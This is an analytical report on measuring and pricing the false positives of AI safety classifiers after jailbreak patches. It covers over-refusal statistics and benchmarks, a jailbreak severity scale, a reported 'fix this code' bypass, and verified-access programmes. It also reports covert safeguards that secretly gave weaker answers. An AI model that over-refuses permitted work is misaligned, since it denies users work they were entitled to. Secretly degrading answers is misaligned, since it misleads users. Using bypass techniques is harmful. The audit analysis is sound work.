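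A retrained classifier may allow some requests that the old one blocked, so the auditor has to count changes in both directions. If the new classifier blocks b harmless requests that the old one allowed, and allows c that the old one blocked, the added rate among n harmless requests is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose experts judge 500 requests from security staff to be harmless. The new classifier blocks 110 that the old one allowed and allows 10 that the old one blocked. The false-positive rate for security staff therefore rises by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 16 to 24 points.

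Requests that both classifiers treat the same way don't affect b or c, so experts can concentrate on the requests where the classifiers disagree, mixed with a random sample of the rest. The sample keeps the experts from guessing the verdicts and shows roughly how many of all requests were harmless.

### An example with three groups

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 harmless requests in a day and patches its classifier. All the figures are invented.

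| Group | Harmless requests | Added false-positive rate | Added blocks | Share of blocks | Cost per block (units) | Total cost (units) | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 34% | 3 | 1,200 | 61% |
| Other developers | 38,000 | 2% | 760 | 64% | 1 | 760 | 38% |
| Everyone else | 60,000 | 0.05% | 30 | 3% | 0.5 | 15 | 1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.19% | 1,190 | | | 1,975 | |

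The developer could truthfully say that the patch blocks an extra 1.19% of harmless requests, but for security staff it blocks an extra one in five. They send 2% of the harmless requests, yet they get 34% of the added blocks and bear 61% of the cost.

Other developers still get the most blocks, so a company that wanted fewer complaints might start with ordinary debugging. One that wanted to reduce the total cost would start with security work, because halving the added rate there would save 600 units, compared with 380 for other developers.

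The cost shares depend on the weights in the sixth column, which are much less certain than the counts. If a block on security staff had a weight of one, as it does for other developers, their share of the cost would fall to 34%. They bear more than half the cost as long as their weight is at least about twice that of other developers. An auditor should publish the blocks and the weights separately so that readers can try their own weights.

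### How many requests to sample

A random sample of 1,000 requests from this traffic would include only about 20 from security staff, so the auditor has to sample each group separately. The largest group also needs a large sample because its rate is so low. If the auditor tested 500 requests from everyone else and found no added blocks, the 95% Wilson interval would still reach 0.76%, or 457 of the 60,000 requests, which is more than security staff's 400. With 20,000 requests and 10 added blocks, the interval would run from about 0.03% to 0.09%, or 16 to 55 blocks. Running two classifiers on 20,000 requests takes little effort, and the experts would read only a small part of them.

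Auditors who compare many groups will find differences even where none exist. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10%. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per group and 4.6 with 400. They recommend shuffling the outcomes among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. They estimate that an auditor needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points above the others, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points.

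These figures assume that every request is independent. In real traffic, one engineer may send dozens of similar requests, and the classifier will probably treat them alike. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how users react to refusals and found that, in one set of conversations, accounting for repeat users made the standard error more than six times as large. Sampling a few requests from each of many users is better than sampling many requests from a few.

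### Lessons from toxicity filters

Sabadin and colleagues review several cases of unequal error rates. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A widely used toxicity score rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored friendly mock insults like real ones. Names of minority groups can also raise a toxicity score because they often appear in abusive training examples. A security classifier could make the same kind of mistake if most of the exploit code in its training data came from attacks.

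The mix of examples in a test can create or exaggerate a gap in false-positive rates between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on a standard set of hateful and harmless sentences. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Among sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Of the model's 13 false positives about Black people, 8 contained reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

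To measure which groups bear the burden of false positives, an auditor should keep each group's real mix of tasks. Security staff may get more blocks because more of their requests resemble attacks. Comparing only identical requests would remove that difference and much of the burden the audit is meant to measure. Matched requests are useful for finding the cause of the blocks. For example, the auditor could send the same repair request with and without the word "exploit".

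A control can rule out other explanations for a gap in false positives between groups. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English about 28 percentage points more often than prompts in standard English. The researchers also tested typing errors that altered the text by a similar amount, and concluded that the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar text. An auditor could similarly check whether a security classifier reacts to exploit code or to any unusual program.

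An audit should also report missed attacks for each group's kind of work. In Sabadin and colleagues' test of five open systems in eleven languages, a keyword filter flagged none of the harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also missed all the implicit hate, because its word list was in another script. Judged by false positives alone, the filter would appear to treat Hindi speakers best. A security classifier that could not read an obscure programming language would likewise never flag harmless code in that language, but it would also miss attacks written in it. The researchers work for or with a company that sells safety software, but they tested only openly available systems and published their method.

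### What over-refusal benchmarks can and can't measure

Over-refusal means refusing a request that has a safe and plausible answer. *XSTest* and *OR-Bench* are the classic tests of it. *XSTest* (2023) used 250 handwritten safe prompts to show that several leading models of the time refused requests because individual words sounded dangerous. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 automatically generated prompts, and its definition of over-refusal also covers borderline cases, such as a shop owner asking which common shoplifting methods to look out for.

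The classic over-refusal tests are now too easy to reveal much about a new patch. In August 2026, Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections on six current models and found the tests close to saturated (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jordan also recorded blocks by the companies' classifiers separately from refusals by the models. An audit of a classifier patch needs to make the same distinction.

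Newer benchmarks cover more specialised uses:

- *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests agents that use software tools. The older benchmarks look only at a model's reply, so they can't detect whether an agent carried out an action that the user had authorised.
- *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that listen to audio. One refused 48.8% of harmless queries, and refusals fell on average when the researchers added a written description of the background.
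- *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tests questions about criminal law. Stating a legal authority could make refusals more likely, much as the word "authorized" seemed to in the defence competition.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to biology requests, has the most useful design for an audit. It contains 47 sets of three requests, and each set asks for the same protein-design task with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The benchmark also includes 15 requests that any model should refuse. Without them, a model that refuses nothing would appear to have the best safeguards for scientists. Three of the models refused only about 1% of these 15 requests.

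The researchers score each model by the share of dual-use requests it refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. This score measures judgement better than the refusal rate does, but it counts every refused dual-use request as a success. Those requests describe legitimate research, so a high score can mean that many scientists don't get help. For an audit of false positives, experts should label each dual-use request individually.

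The method is also harder to apply to security. The risk in a biology request often shows in the name of the organism, but harmless and harmful security requests can have the same text, so an auditor can't always write a matched set.

The instructions that accompany a request also affect the results. Weidener and colleagues tested several versions of these instructions on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. An auditor should therefore copy the instructions and tools each group uses.

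### Requests, sessions, users or tasks

The same blocks can look rare or common depending on whether the auditor measures the share of requests, sessions or people affected. Suppose the 2,000 security requests in the example came from 50 people, each of whom had four sessions of 10 requests. The patch adds 400 blocks, or 20% of requests. If it blocks every request in some sessions and none in the others, it affects 40 of the 200 sessions. If the blocks are spread evenly, it affects all 200. The patch could affect anywhere from 10 to 50 people.

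The false-positive rate per request is the easiest to compare between classifiers. The rate per session shows how often work gets interrupted, and the rate per user shows whether the patch affects many people occasionally or a few people constantly. The share of tasks that people can no longer complete measures the harm most closely, but calculating it requires knowing what each person was trying to do.

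Even one research team can define refusals in two ways. When Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on offensive puzzles, they counted a refusal only if the attempt failed. In their defensive exercise, they counted any attempt that contained a refusal, even if the agent tried again and got the right answer. Both definitions are reasonable, but a reader can't compare the two refusal rates directly.

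Tasks matter most for agents. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model coordinates a series of protein-design programs, a refusal at any step stops the whole series. If each request has the same chance f of an added block, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one in a task of m requests is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

| Group | Added rate per request | Tasks of 10 requests with an added block | Tasks of 50 requests with an added block |
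|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Other developers | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Everyone else | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A rate of 2% sounds tolerable, but by this calculation it would interrupt nearly two-thirds of a developer's long tasks.

These figures are probably too high because they assume that blocks are independent. Requests in one task share a subject and often the same code, so blocks tend to cluster. If a classifier blocked either every request in a task or none of them, a 2% rate would affect 2% of tasks, however long they were. The true figure for other developers' 50-request tasks is probably between 2% and 64%.

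Real blocks cluster by subject. In Okonkwo and colleagues' tests of Fable 5 on medical exam questions, 92% of the refused questions came from the part on basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a monitor that watches agents for leaks, found that its alerts also clustered, so the alert rate per action didn't show how many tasks the monitor would stop. An auditor should replay whole tasks instead of relying on the formula, and count only the tasks that the old classifier would have let finish.

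### Putting a price on a block

A false block can waste time, leave the user with a worse answer and delay the repair of a flaw. The average cost is:

c = t·w + (p₁ − p₂)·V + k·m·L

Here t is the time lost in hours and w is the value of an hour. The user would have completed the task with probability p₁ using the blocked model, and completes it with probability p₂ using the fallback or another tool. V is the value of a completed task, excluding any harm from an unrepaired flaw. The last term covers that harm and is the product of k, the chance that the request would have led to a repair, m, the delay in days, and L, the expected harm per day the flaw stays open.

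Suppose a block wastes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, which costs $30. The fallback lowers the chance of completing a $400 task from 60% to 50%, which costs another $40. One in 200 blocked requests would have led to a repair, and the block delays that repair by 10 days. At an expected harm of $500 a day, the delay adds an average of $25 per block, for a total of $95. If the flaw is in a widely used program and the expected harm is $20,000 a day, the average cost of delay rises to $1,000 per block, far more than the other costs combined.

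A developer can estimate the time lost by checking its logs for how long users take to return to the task and by asking some of them to keep a record. Trying again may only waste more time. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded 1,115 refused questions about rare diseases more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 91% of them. Some blocks also come late, as on another medical test where 39 of 305 refusals came after the model had written a substantial part of its reasoning.

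The developer can estimate the loss in quality by privately having both models answer the same wrongly blocked requests and asking experts to grade the results. The loss will vary with difficulty. On the medical exam, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, mostly because it refused them. The three other models, including Opus 4.8, all got 215 of those right, so a working fallback would have recovered most of the lost answers. On a harder test for specialists, Fable 5 got 66% of the questions it answered right, while Opus 4.8 got 53% of the whole test right. That suggests a larger loss, though the two figures don't cover the same questions.

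The delay in repairing flaws is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knows in advance which blocked request would have led to a serious flaw. Maintainers could supply the dates when they began looking for past flaws, found them and released the repairs. An auditor could then estimate how much later each repair would have come without the model's help.

Much of this last cost falls on people who never sent a request. If delayed repairs account for two of the three units assigned to each block of security staff in the example, then 800 of the 1,975 units fall on people who use the vulnerable software, and security staff bear about 20% of the total instead of 61%. An audit should list these software users as a separate group, even though they don't appear in the developer's traffic.

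### Requests that experts disagree about

Experts reading a dual-use request see the same text as the classifier, and they may not agree on whether it is harmless. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared trained raters and two classifiers on pairs of prompts and generated images. Each of the three judged between 24% and 34% of the pairs unsafe, but all three agreed on only 9%. Similar overall rates can therefore hide large disagreements about individual cases.

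It may help to ask reviewers about the harm of removing a text as well as the harm of keeping it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two students read 500 sentences from the web and decided whether to remove each one from a model's training data. They could also describe the harm of either choice. They would have kept 91% of the sentences that the safety classifiers flagged. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but people who keep most sentences often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

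The auditor could similarly ask security experts what an attacker would gain from an answer and what a defender would lose from a block. The experts should also see any evidence of authorisation that the developer holds, such as a verified account. If they still disagree, the auditor can report a range, because a single figure would hide a disagreement about policy that more data can't settle. Suppose the experts all call 400 of the 500 security requests harmless and disagree about the other 100, and the patch adds 60 blocks in the first group and 40 in the second. The added block rate is 15% without the disputed requests and 20% with them.

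### Private code, missing users and impostors

Security requests often contain a company's private code or details of unfixed flaws. An auditor can't publish them and may not be allowed to read them. Customers could volunteer samples, but companies with the most sensitive code will probably refuse. Both classifiers could instead run inside the customer's systems, with the customer's staff labelling the requests and sending back only the counts, but outsiders would then have to trust the labels.

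Auditors can release some information about conversations without releasing the text. Kireyev published labels, risk scores and hashes, which are short codes calculated from each conversation. People with access to the original datasets can use the hashes to match the labels to the conversations. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their 15 most dangerous prompts but published hashes, so that anyone who gets the text through approved channels can check that it hasn't changed. Hashes don't help people who can't get the text, and they can't show that a label is right.

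A sample of current traffic also leaves out the people who have stopped asking. Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of 13 sets of conversations, a refusal lowered the chance of another message from the user by an estimated 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. Most of the models are old, and the study didn't track whether people gave up their accounts.

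The study shows why an auditor can't measure false-positive costs just by counting the users who leave after a block. For one model, people who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. Continuing isn't a sign of satisfaction either. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

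The developer could measure how much legitimate work the patch drives away by first giving it to a random half of accounts. A month later, the developer would compare how much work security staff in each half do on the model, including those who have stopped using it. The other half goes without the patch for that month, so this method suits only jailbreaks that do little harm. For more serious ones, the auditor can sample requests from before the patch, or from an older model with looser safeguards.

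Some people in the security group may be attackers claiming to be professionals. Suppose 10% of the group's supposedly harmless requests come from attackers, and the patch blocks 90% of those. If the measured false-positive rate is 20%, the rate for real professionals would be only about 12%. The error would be smaller if the attackers' requests looked like everyone else's, because the classifier would block both at similar rates.

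To reduce this error, an auditor can recruit people through employers, professional bodies or a verified-access programme. Verified users often get looser safeguards, so the auditor has to run their requests through the public classifier. Verified users also tend to have employers who could complete the paperwork, so the audit needs a separate sample of students, freelancers and volunteer maintainers, even if it is harder to confirm who they are.

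### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't repeat an audit from a block rate alone. They would need:

- the definition of each group, its share of traffic, and the number of users and requests in the sample
- for each group, the number of harmless requests that both classifiers blocked, only the old one blocked, only the new one blocked, and neither blocked
- the same counts for requests that the safeguards should block, including examples of the reported jailbreak
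- the labelling instructions, the labellers' backgrounds, how often they agreed, and separate results for disputed requests
- the number of sessions, users and tasks affected, and what happened after each block, such as a fallback or a refusal
- the cost of a block for each group and how the developer estimated it

They would also need to run both versions of the classifier, so the developer would have to preserve each version with its thresholds. Public access would be risky, because attackers could send thousands of prompts and study what gets through. The developer could instead let vetted auditors submit a limited number of their own requests. The auditors should have no financial ties to the developer. Weidener and colleagues followed a similar rule when they used AI models to judge answers, choosing only judges from companies whose models they were not testing.

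The counts are the most useful part to publish and the least risky. They reveal no customer's code and give attackers little help in finding a bypass. Anyone could use four numbers per group and the group's share of traffic to calculate the average rate, each group's added rate and its uncertainty. They could then apply their own estimate of how much harm a block does.

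## Possible responses to a reported jailbreak and whom each one burdens

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it, leave it open and watch for misuse, widen the safety margin, retrain the classifier on a broader description of harm, limit the affected abilities to verified users, or withdraw the model. Each response burdens different people. CNAS recommended that the US government match its response to the risk a jailbreak creates.

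| Response | Effect on attackers | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it open and monitor | They can use the technique until the developer notices and bans them | People they attack in the meantime |
| Patch narrowly | They lose the reported technique and close variants | People whose work resembles the technique |
| Widen the safety margin | They lose many borderline requests, however they word them | Security staff and programmers |
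| Retrain on a broader description of harm | They may also lose techniques nobody has reported | The developer, and users who wait for the new classifier |
| Restrict to verified users | They need a false identity or a stolen account | Legitimate users who can't or won't get verified |
| Withdraw the model | They lose the model entirely | All users |

Leaving a jailbreak open burdens legitimate users very little, although the developer has to store and review their traffic to spot misuse. This response makes the most sense when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But monitoring often catches attackers only after the model has answered, and a software attack may need only one answer. If the developer misjudges the jailbreak's danger, the people harmed may never have used the model.

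A narrow patch is quick, but attackers can move to another company's model. Developers could make that harder by acting together. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the safety organisation Gleave runs, proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, built from defences some developers already use. If every company blocked the same technique, fewer attackers would find another model to use it on. But defenders wrongly blocked would also have fewer alternatives, and both groups could still use open-weight models.

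Widening the safety margin is also quick, because it requires only a new threshold. It offers some protection against unreported techniques, because attackers have to disguise their requests more thoroughly to get them through. But it affects everyone whose requests look slightly suspicious, including people whose work has nothing to do with the jailbreak. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, lowering the threshold blocked about 26 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

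Retraining a classifier on a better description of harm can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, but it takes longer than a narrow patch. Anthropic released its retrained biology classifier about two months after Fable 5's launch. A developer in a hurry could make a narrow patch first and remove it once a retrained classifier blocks the technique on its own. Retraining will probably help less in cybersecurity, where an engineer and an intruder can send the same text.

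Withdrawing the model stops even misuse that nobody has discovered, but it also stops all defensive work done with it. For jailbreaks that give attackers new abilities, CNAS suggests that the government help likely targets strengthen their security. This works whichever model the attackers use and doesn't block anyone's requests, but it would usually take longer than a patch, and the government and the owners of the systems would have to pay for it.

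### What Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block

How much a wider margin or a new patch burdens users depends on what the developer already blocks on purpose. Shortly after Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers were trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or improving malware, evading security software, stealing data | Block all |
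| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

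Anthropic therefore blocks professional penetration testers by design. It says the high-risk activities are part of security professionals' day-to-day work, and acknowledges that defenders also regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It prohibits those techniques because they have a high potential for harm and often appear in real attacks. By contrast, the incident response work that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute saw rerouted on launch day is in the benign category, so blocking it was a mistake even by Anthropic's own rules.

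Some of the boundaries are hard for users to predict. Repairing a simple flaw is benign, but finding one that only a top expert would notice is high-risk. A programmer who asks why a program crashes may not know which kind of flaw is responsible until the model has found it. Similarly, studying malware is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but an analyst may need to get a damaged sample running to study it.

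The boundary between high and low risk also depends on what other models can do. As those models improve, flaws that were once hard to find move into the low-risk category. The classifier will then block work that Anthropic no longer considers dangerous, unless the company relaxes the rules as it did for Fable 5.1.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic published the categories together with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

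- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The score is lower if an expert has to sort useful answers from useless ones.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
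- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work and that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The raters add the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, labelled informational, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Raters can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because no fix is available soon or because the technique is more dangerous when combined with another.

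*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0. The rule about capability gain is sensible because it accounts for displacement.

### Rating the Fable 5 technique

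On Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would rate CJS-0. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the reported results, so the capability gain is zero and raters would not go on to assess the other axes.

The result would change if "fix this code" also led Fable 5 to find flaws that other available models could not. Whether it did is disputed, because David Sacks had said that the bypass gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities. The other scores would then count, and some would be high. Discoverability would get nearly full marks because the press had published the wording. Breadth would be above zero because the technique worked on more than one flaw. Ease of weaponisation is less clear, because the request was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts.

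The number of exploits Fable 5 wrote matters less than whether weaker models could write all of them. If they could, the capability gain would be zero.

CNAS proposed different axes a few days before Anthropic's draft. They cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can reproduce the technique. The second axis is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail during a long attack. But CNAS doesn't explain how to combine the axes, so two raters could agree on every fact and still recommend different responses.

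Anthropic said it would use its severity scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, and promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe ones. But while the export controls were in force, it had already patched a technique that, by its own account, would rate CJS-0. If a government insists on a patch for a low-scoring jailbreak, users will still face the patch's false positives.

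### Criticisms of the scale

The companies that wrote the scale would also use it to rate their own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software companies maintaining the system that scores flaws in their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but warn that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to boast about withstanding outside tests. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system. That could give the industry a common standard, but the Forum's members are also developers.

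The rule against lowering a score protects against a developer arguing for a lower one later, but it doesn't help if the developer gets the capability gain wrong at the start. A developer could give weaker models many attempts or helpful hints, find that they eventually reproduce the result, and score the gain as zero. Outside raters should therefore choose the comparison models and give each the same instructions and number of attempts.

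The rule can also burden users. If raters score a jailbreak too high at first and can't lower the score, the developer may keep a strict patch longer than necessary. Anthropic's Log4Shell example suggests that a new assessment can produce a lower score when other tools have improved, but raters should also be able to correct a plain mistake.

Resilient Cyber bases other criticisms on experience with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It cites research in which choosing flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, partly because a severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. Similarly, a jailbreak is more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. The author is a founding member of a rival scoring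 project, but the argument doesn't depend on which project succeeds.

The scale also has no score for the harm a patch does to legitimate users. In the formula for a patch's net benefit, capability gain helps estimate the harm prevented, and discoverability helps estimate how many attackers will try the technique. Two jailbreaks could both rate CJS-2 even if a patch for one would block ten harmless requests a day and a patch for the other would block ten thousand.

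A developer could fix this by publishing the added false-positive rate for each group of users alongside each severity rating. The two should stay separate, because a single number would hide a judgement about how many blocked repairs are worth one prevented attack.

### Anthropic's verified access

Verification can separate users whose requests look identical, which neither a new threshold nor retraining can do. But verification didn't help Fable 5 users when the July patch came out, because the free programme described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

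Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms, which now include Mythos models and three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Offensive testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
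| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None set |

Fable models are still not on the list, so a security worker who gets blocked on Fable 5.2 would have to switch to Mythos 5.2. The switch shouldn't reduce capability, but it may cost more, because Pro subscribers can use Mythos models only with usage credits. Anthropic also warns that verified users may still have permitted work refused while it refines the safeguards.

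Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. They must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and that they replace API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

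These demands have a good reason behind them. An attacker who steals a verified user's key also gets the looser safeguards, and a key that expires within a week is less useful to a thief. But a large company probably has staff who can make such changes, while a volunteer who maintains a small program may have to spend a weekend on them.

Participants also have to let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that this is awkward for security work because the stored conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a company's own product. The company has to weigh the help it gets against the chance that someone obtains those records. Some customers' contracts may also forbid them to share the code at all.

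### Who is likely to be left out

Freelance penetration testers are in one of the worst positions. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which isn't meant for penetration testing, so a freelancer would have to apply as a firm to get Red Team Access. A firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, a recent report or client reference, and at least two testers with offensive security certificates, so a person who works alone can't qualify this way.

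Approval for a firm's own systems doesn't cover work for clients. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service, with a target wait of about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts to the model. So a firm that has waited more than two weeks for Red Team Access may have to wait again before using it for a client.

Others who may miss out include:

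- people on Anthropic's free plan, who aren't eligible
- people without a suitable ID, or who don't want to give one to an AI company
- most users of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support the human review the programme requires
- programmers who don't think of debugging as security work and so never apply

The July patch probably affected many of these programmers. Companies can give Defense Access to developers who do some security work, but Anthropic advises against giving it to everyone else. A programmer with no security duties can be wrongly blocked and still have no reason to join the programme.

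OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adapted to defensive work such as looking for flaws and checking fixes. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the expansion came as many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

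Red is harder to get into. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that it is open only to "trusted customer partners", which probably excludes most freelancers and small firms. Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, go through an identity check and set up stronger account security. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. That may favour people with an established reputation over students and other newcomers, even if their work is just as legitimate.

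Like Anthropic, OpenAI has restricted what approved users can do for others. In June, OpenAI's earlier description of the programme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, limited access to approved internal work and excluded products for customers. It also warned that approval was not automatic.

No approval rate seems to be public for either programme, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many security workers verification protects from a patch. The companies could publish the number of applications, approvals and rejections for each type of applicant, along with actual waiting times. These figures would still leave out people who saw the conditions and didn't apply.

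Verification can also concentrate the remaining burden on fewer people. In the earlier invented example, a patch added 400 blocks a day for security staff. Suppose verified users send three-quarters of the security requests and no longer get these blocks. The total falls to 100 a day, but all of them affect people outside the programme, who still have one in five of their requests blocked. If the verified users were also the most effective at complaining, the developer would have less reason to improve the public classifier.

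### Visible and hidden safeguards

A developer also has to decide whether to tell users about a block. Anthropic's cyber and biology safeguards on Fable 5 were visible from the start, but another set was hidden. Anthropic designed the system to give less useful answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about developing advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours of the launch. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make these safeguards visible.

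In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding safeguards. Anthropic said visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly "with very few false positives", but called hiding them the wrong trade-off.

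The explanation is plausible because, in laboratory experiments, attackers who could see how a system responded did much better than those using fixed prompts. An attacker who sees a block knows to try something else, so the developer may block a wider range of requests to catch the next attempt. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker may waste hours on poor answers before suspecting anything.

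In cybersecurity, however, hiding a block could harm defenders more than refusing openly. Suppose an engineer asks a model to check a login system and gets a deliberately weak review. The engineer may conclude that the system is safe and release it with a serious flaw. A refusal would at least have shown that the code still needed checking. If a visible patch causes 100 false blocks that cost $50 each, the total is $5,000. A hidden patch with only 10 false blocks would cost twice as much if each one cost $1,000.

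Hiding the block also works less well against someone writing an exploit, because the attacker can run the code and see that it fails. The attacker might not know whether the safeguards or an ordinary mistake caused the failure, which would cause some delay. Defenders, however, can't easily test whether a review has missed a flaw.

Users also can't report false positives they don't know about. They would have to trust the developer's claim that there were few, and outside auditors couldn't check it by using the product normally. When Anthropic made the hidden safeguards visible, it also said developers who connect to the model directly would get a reason for each refusal. These reasons give attackers some information too, but they make it possible to count mistakes and separate them by cause.

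### The burden on people who report jailbreaks

Developers rely partly on outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do, and often ask a lot of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks, wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific ways to report one, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

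OpenAI and Anthropic set different terms for reporting jailbreaks depending on the subject. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's permission. Participants also don't see the criteria the companies use to judge their reports.

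Anthropic's cyber programme, launched after the export controls, is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the programme doesn't pay, which may not bother researchers with a salary from a university or security company but means that freelancers give up paid work to take part. Anthropic has acknowledged that someone with a valuable jailbreak could sell it to criminals instead.

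Letting researchers tell other developers about a jailbreak is particularly valuable. If a jailbreak works on several models, a patch to one of them mostly sends attackers to the others. A non-disclosure agreement that prevents the researcher from warning those companies makes the patch less useful, while legitimate users still get all of its false positives. Secrecy for a limited time is reasonable, because publishing a working technique before the fix would help attackers, but it is harder to justify once the developer has fixed the problem.

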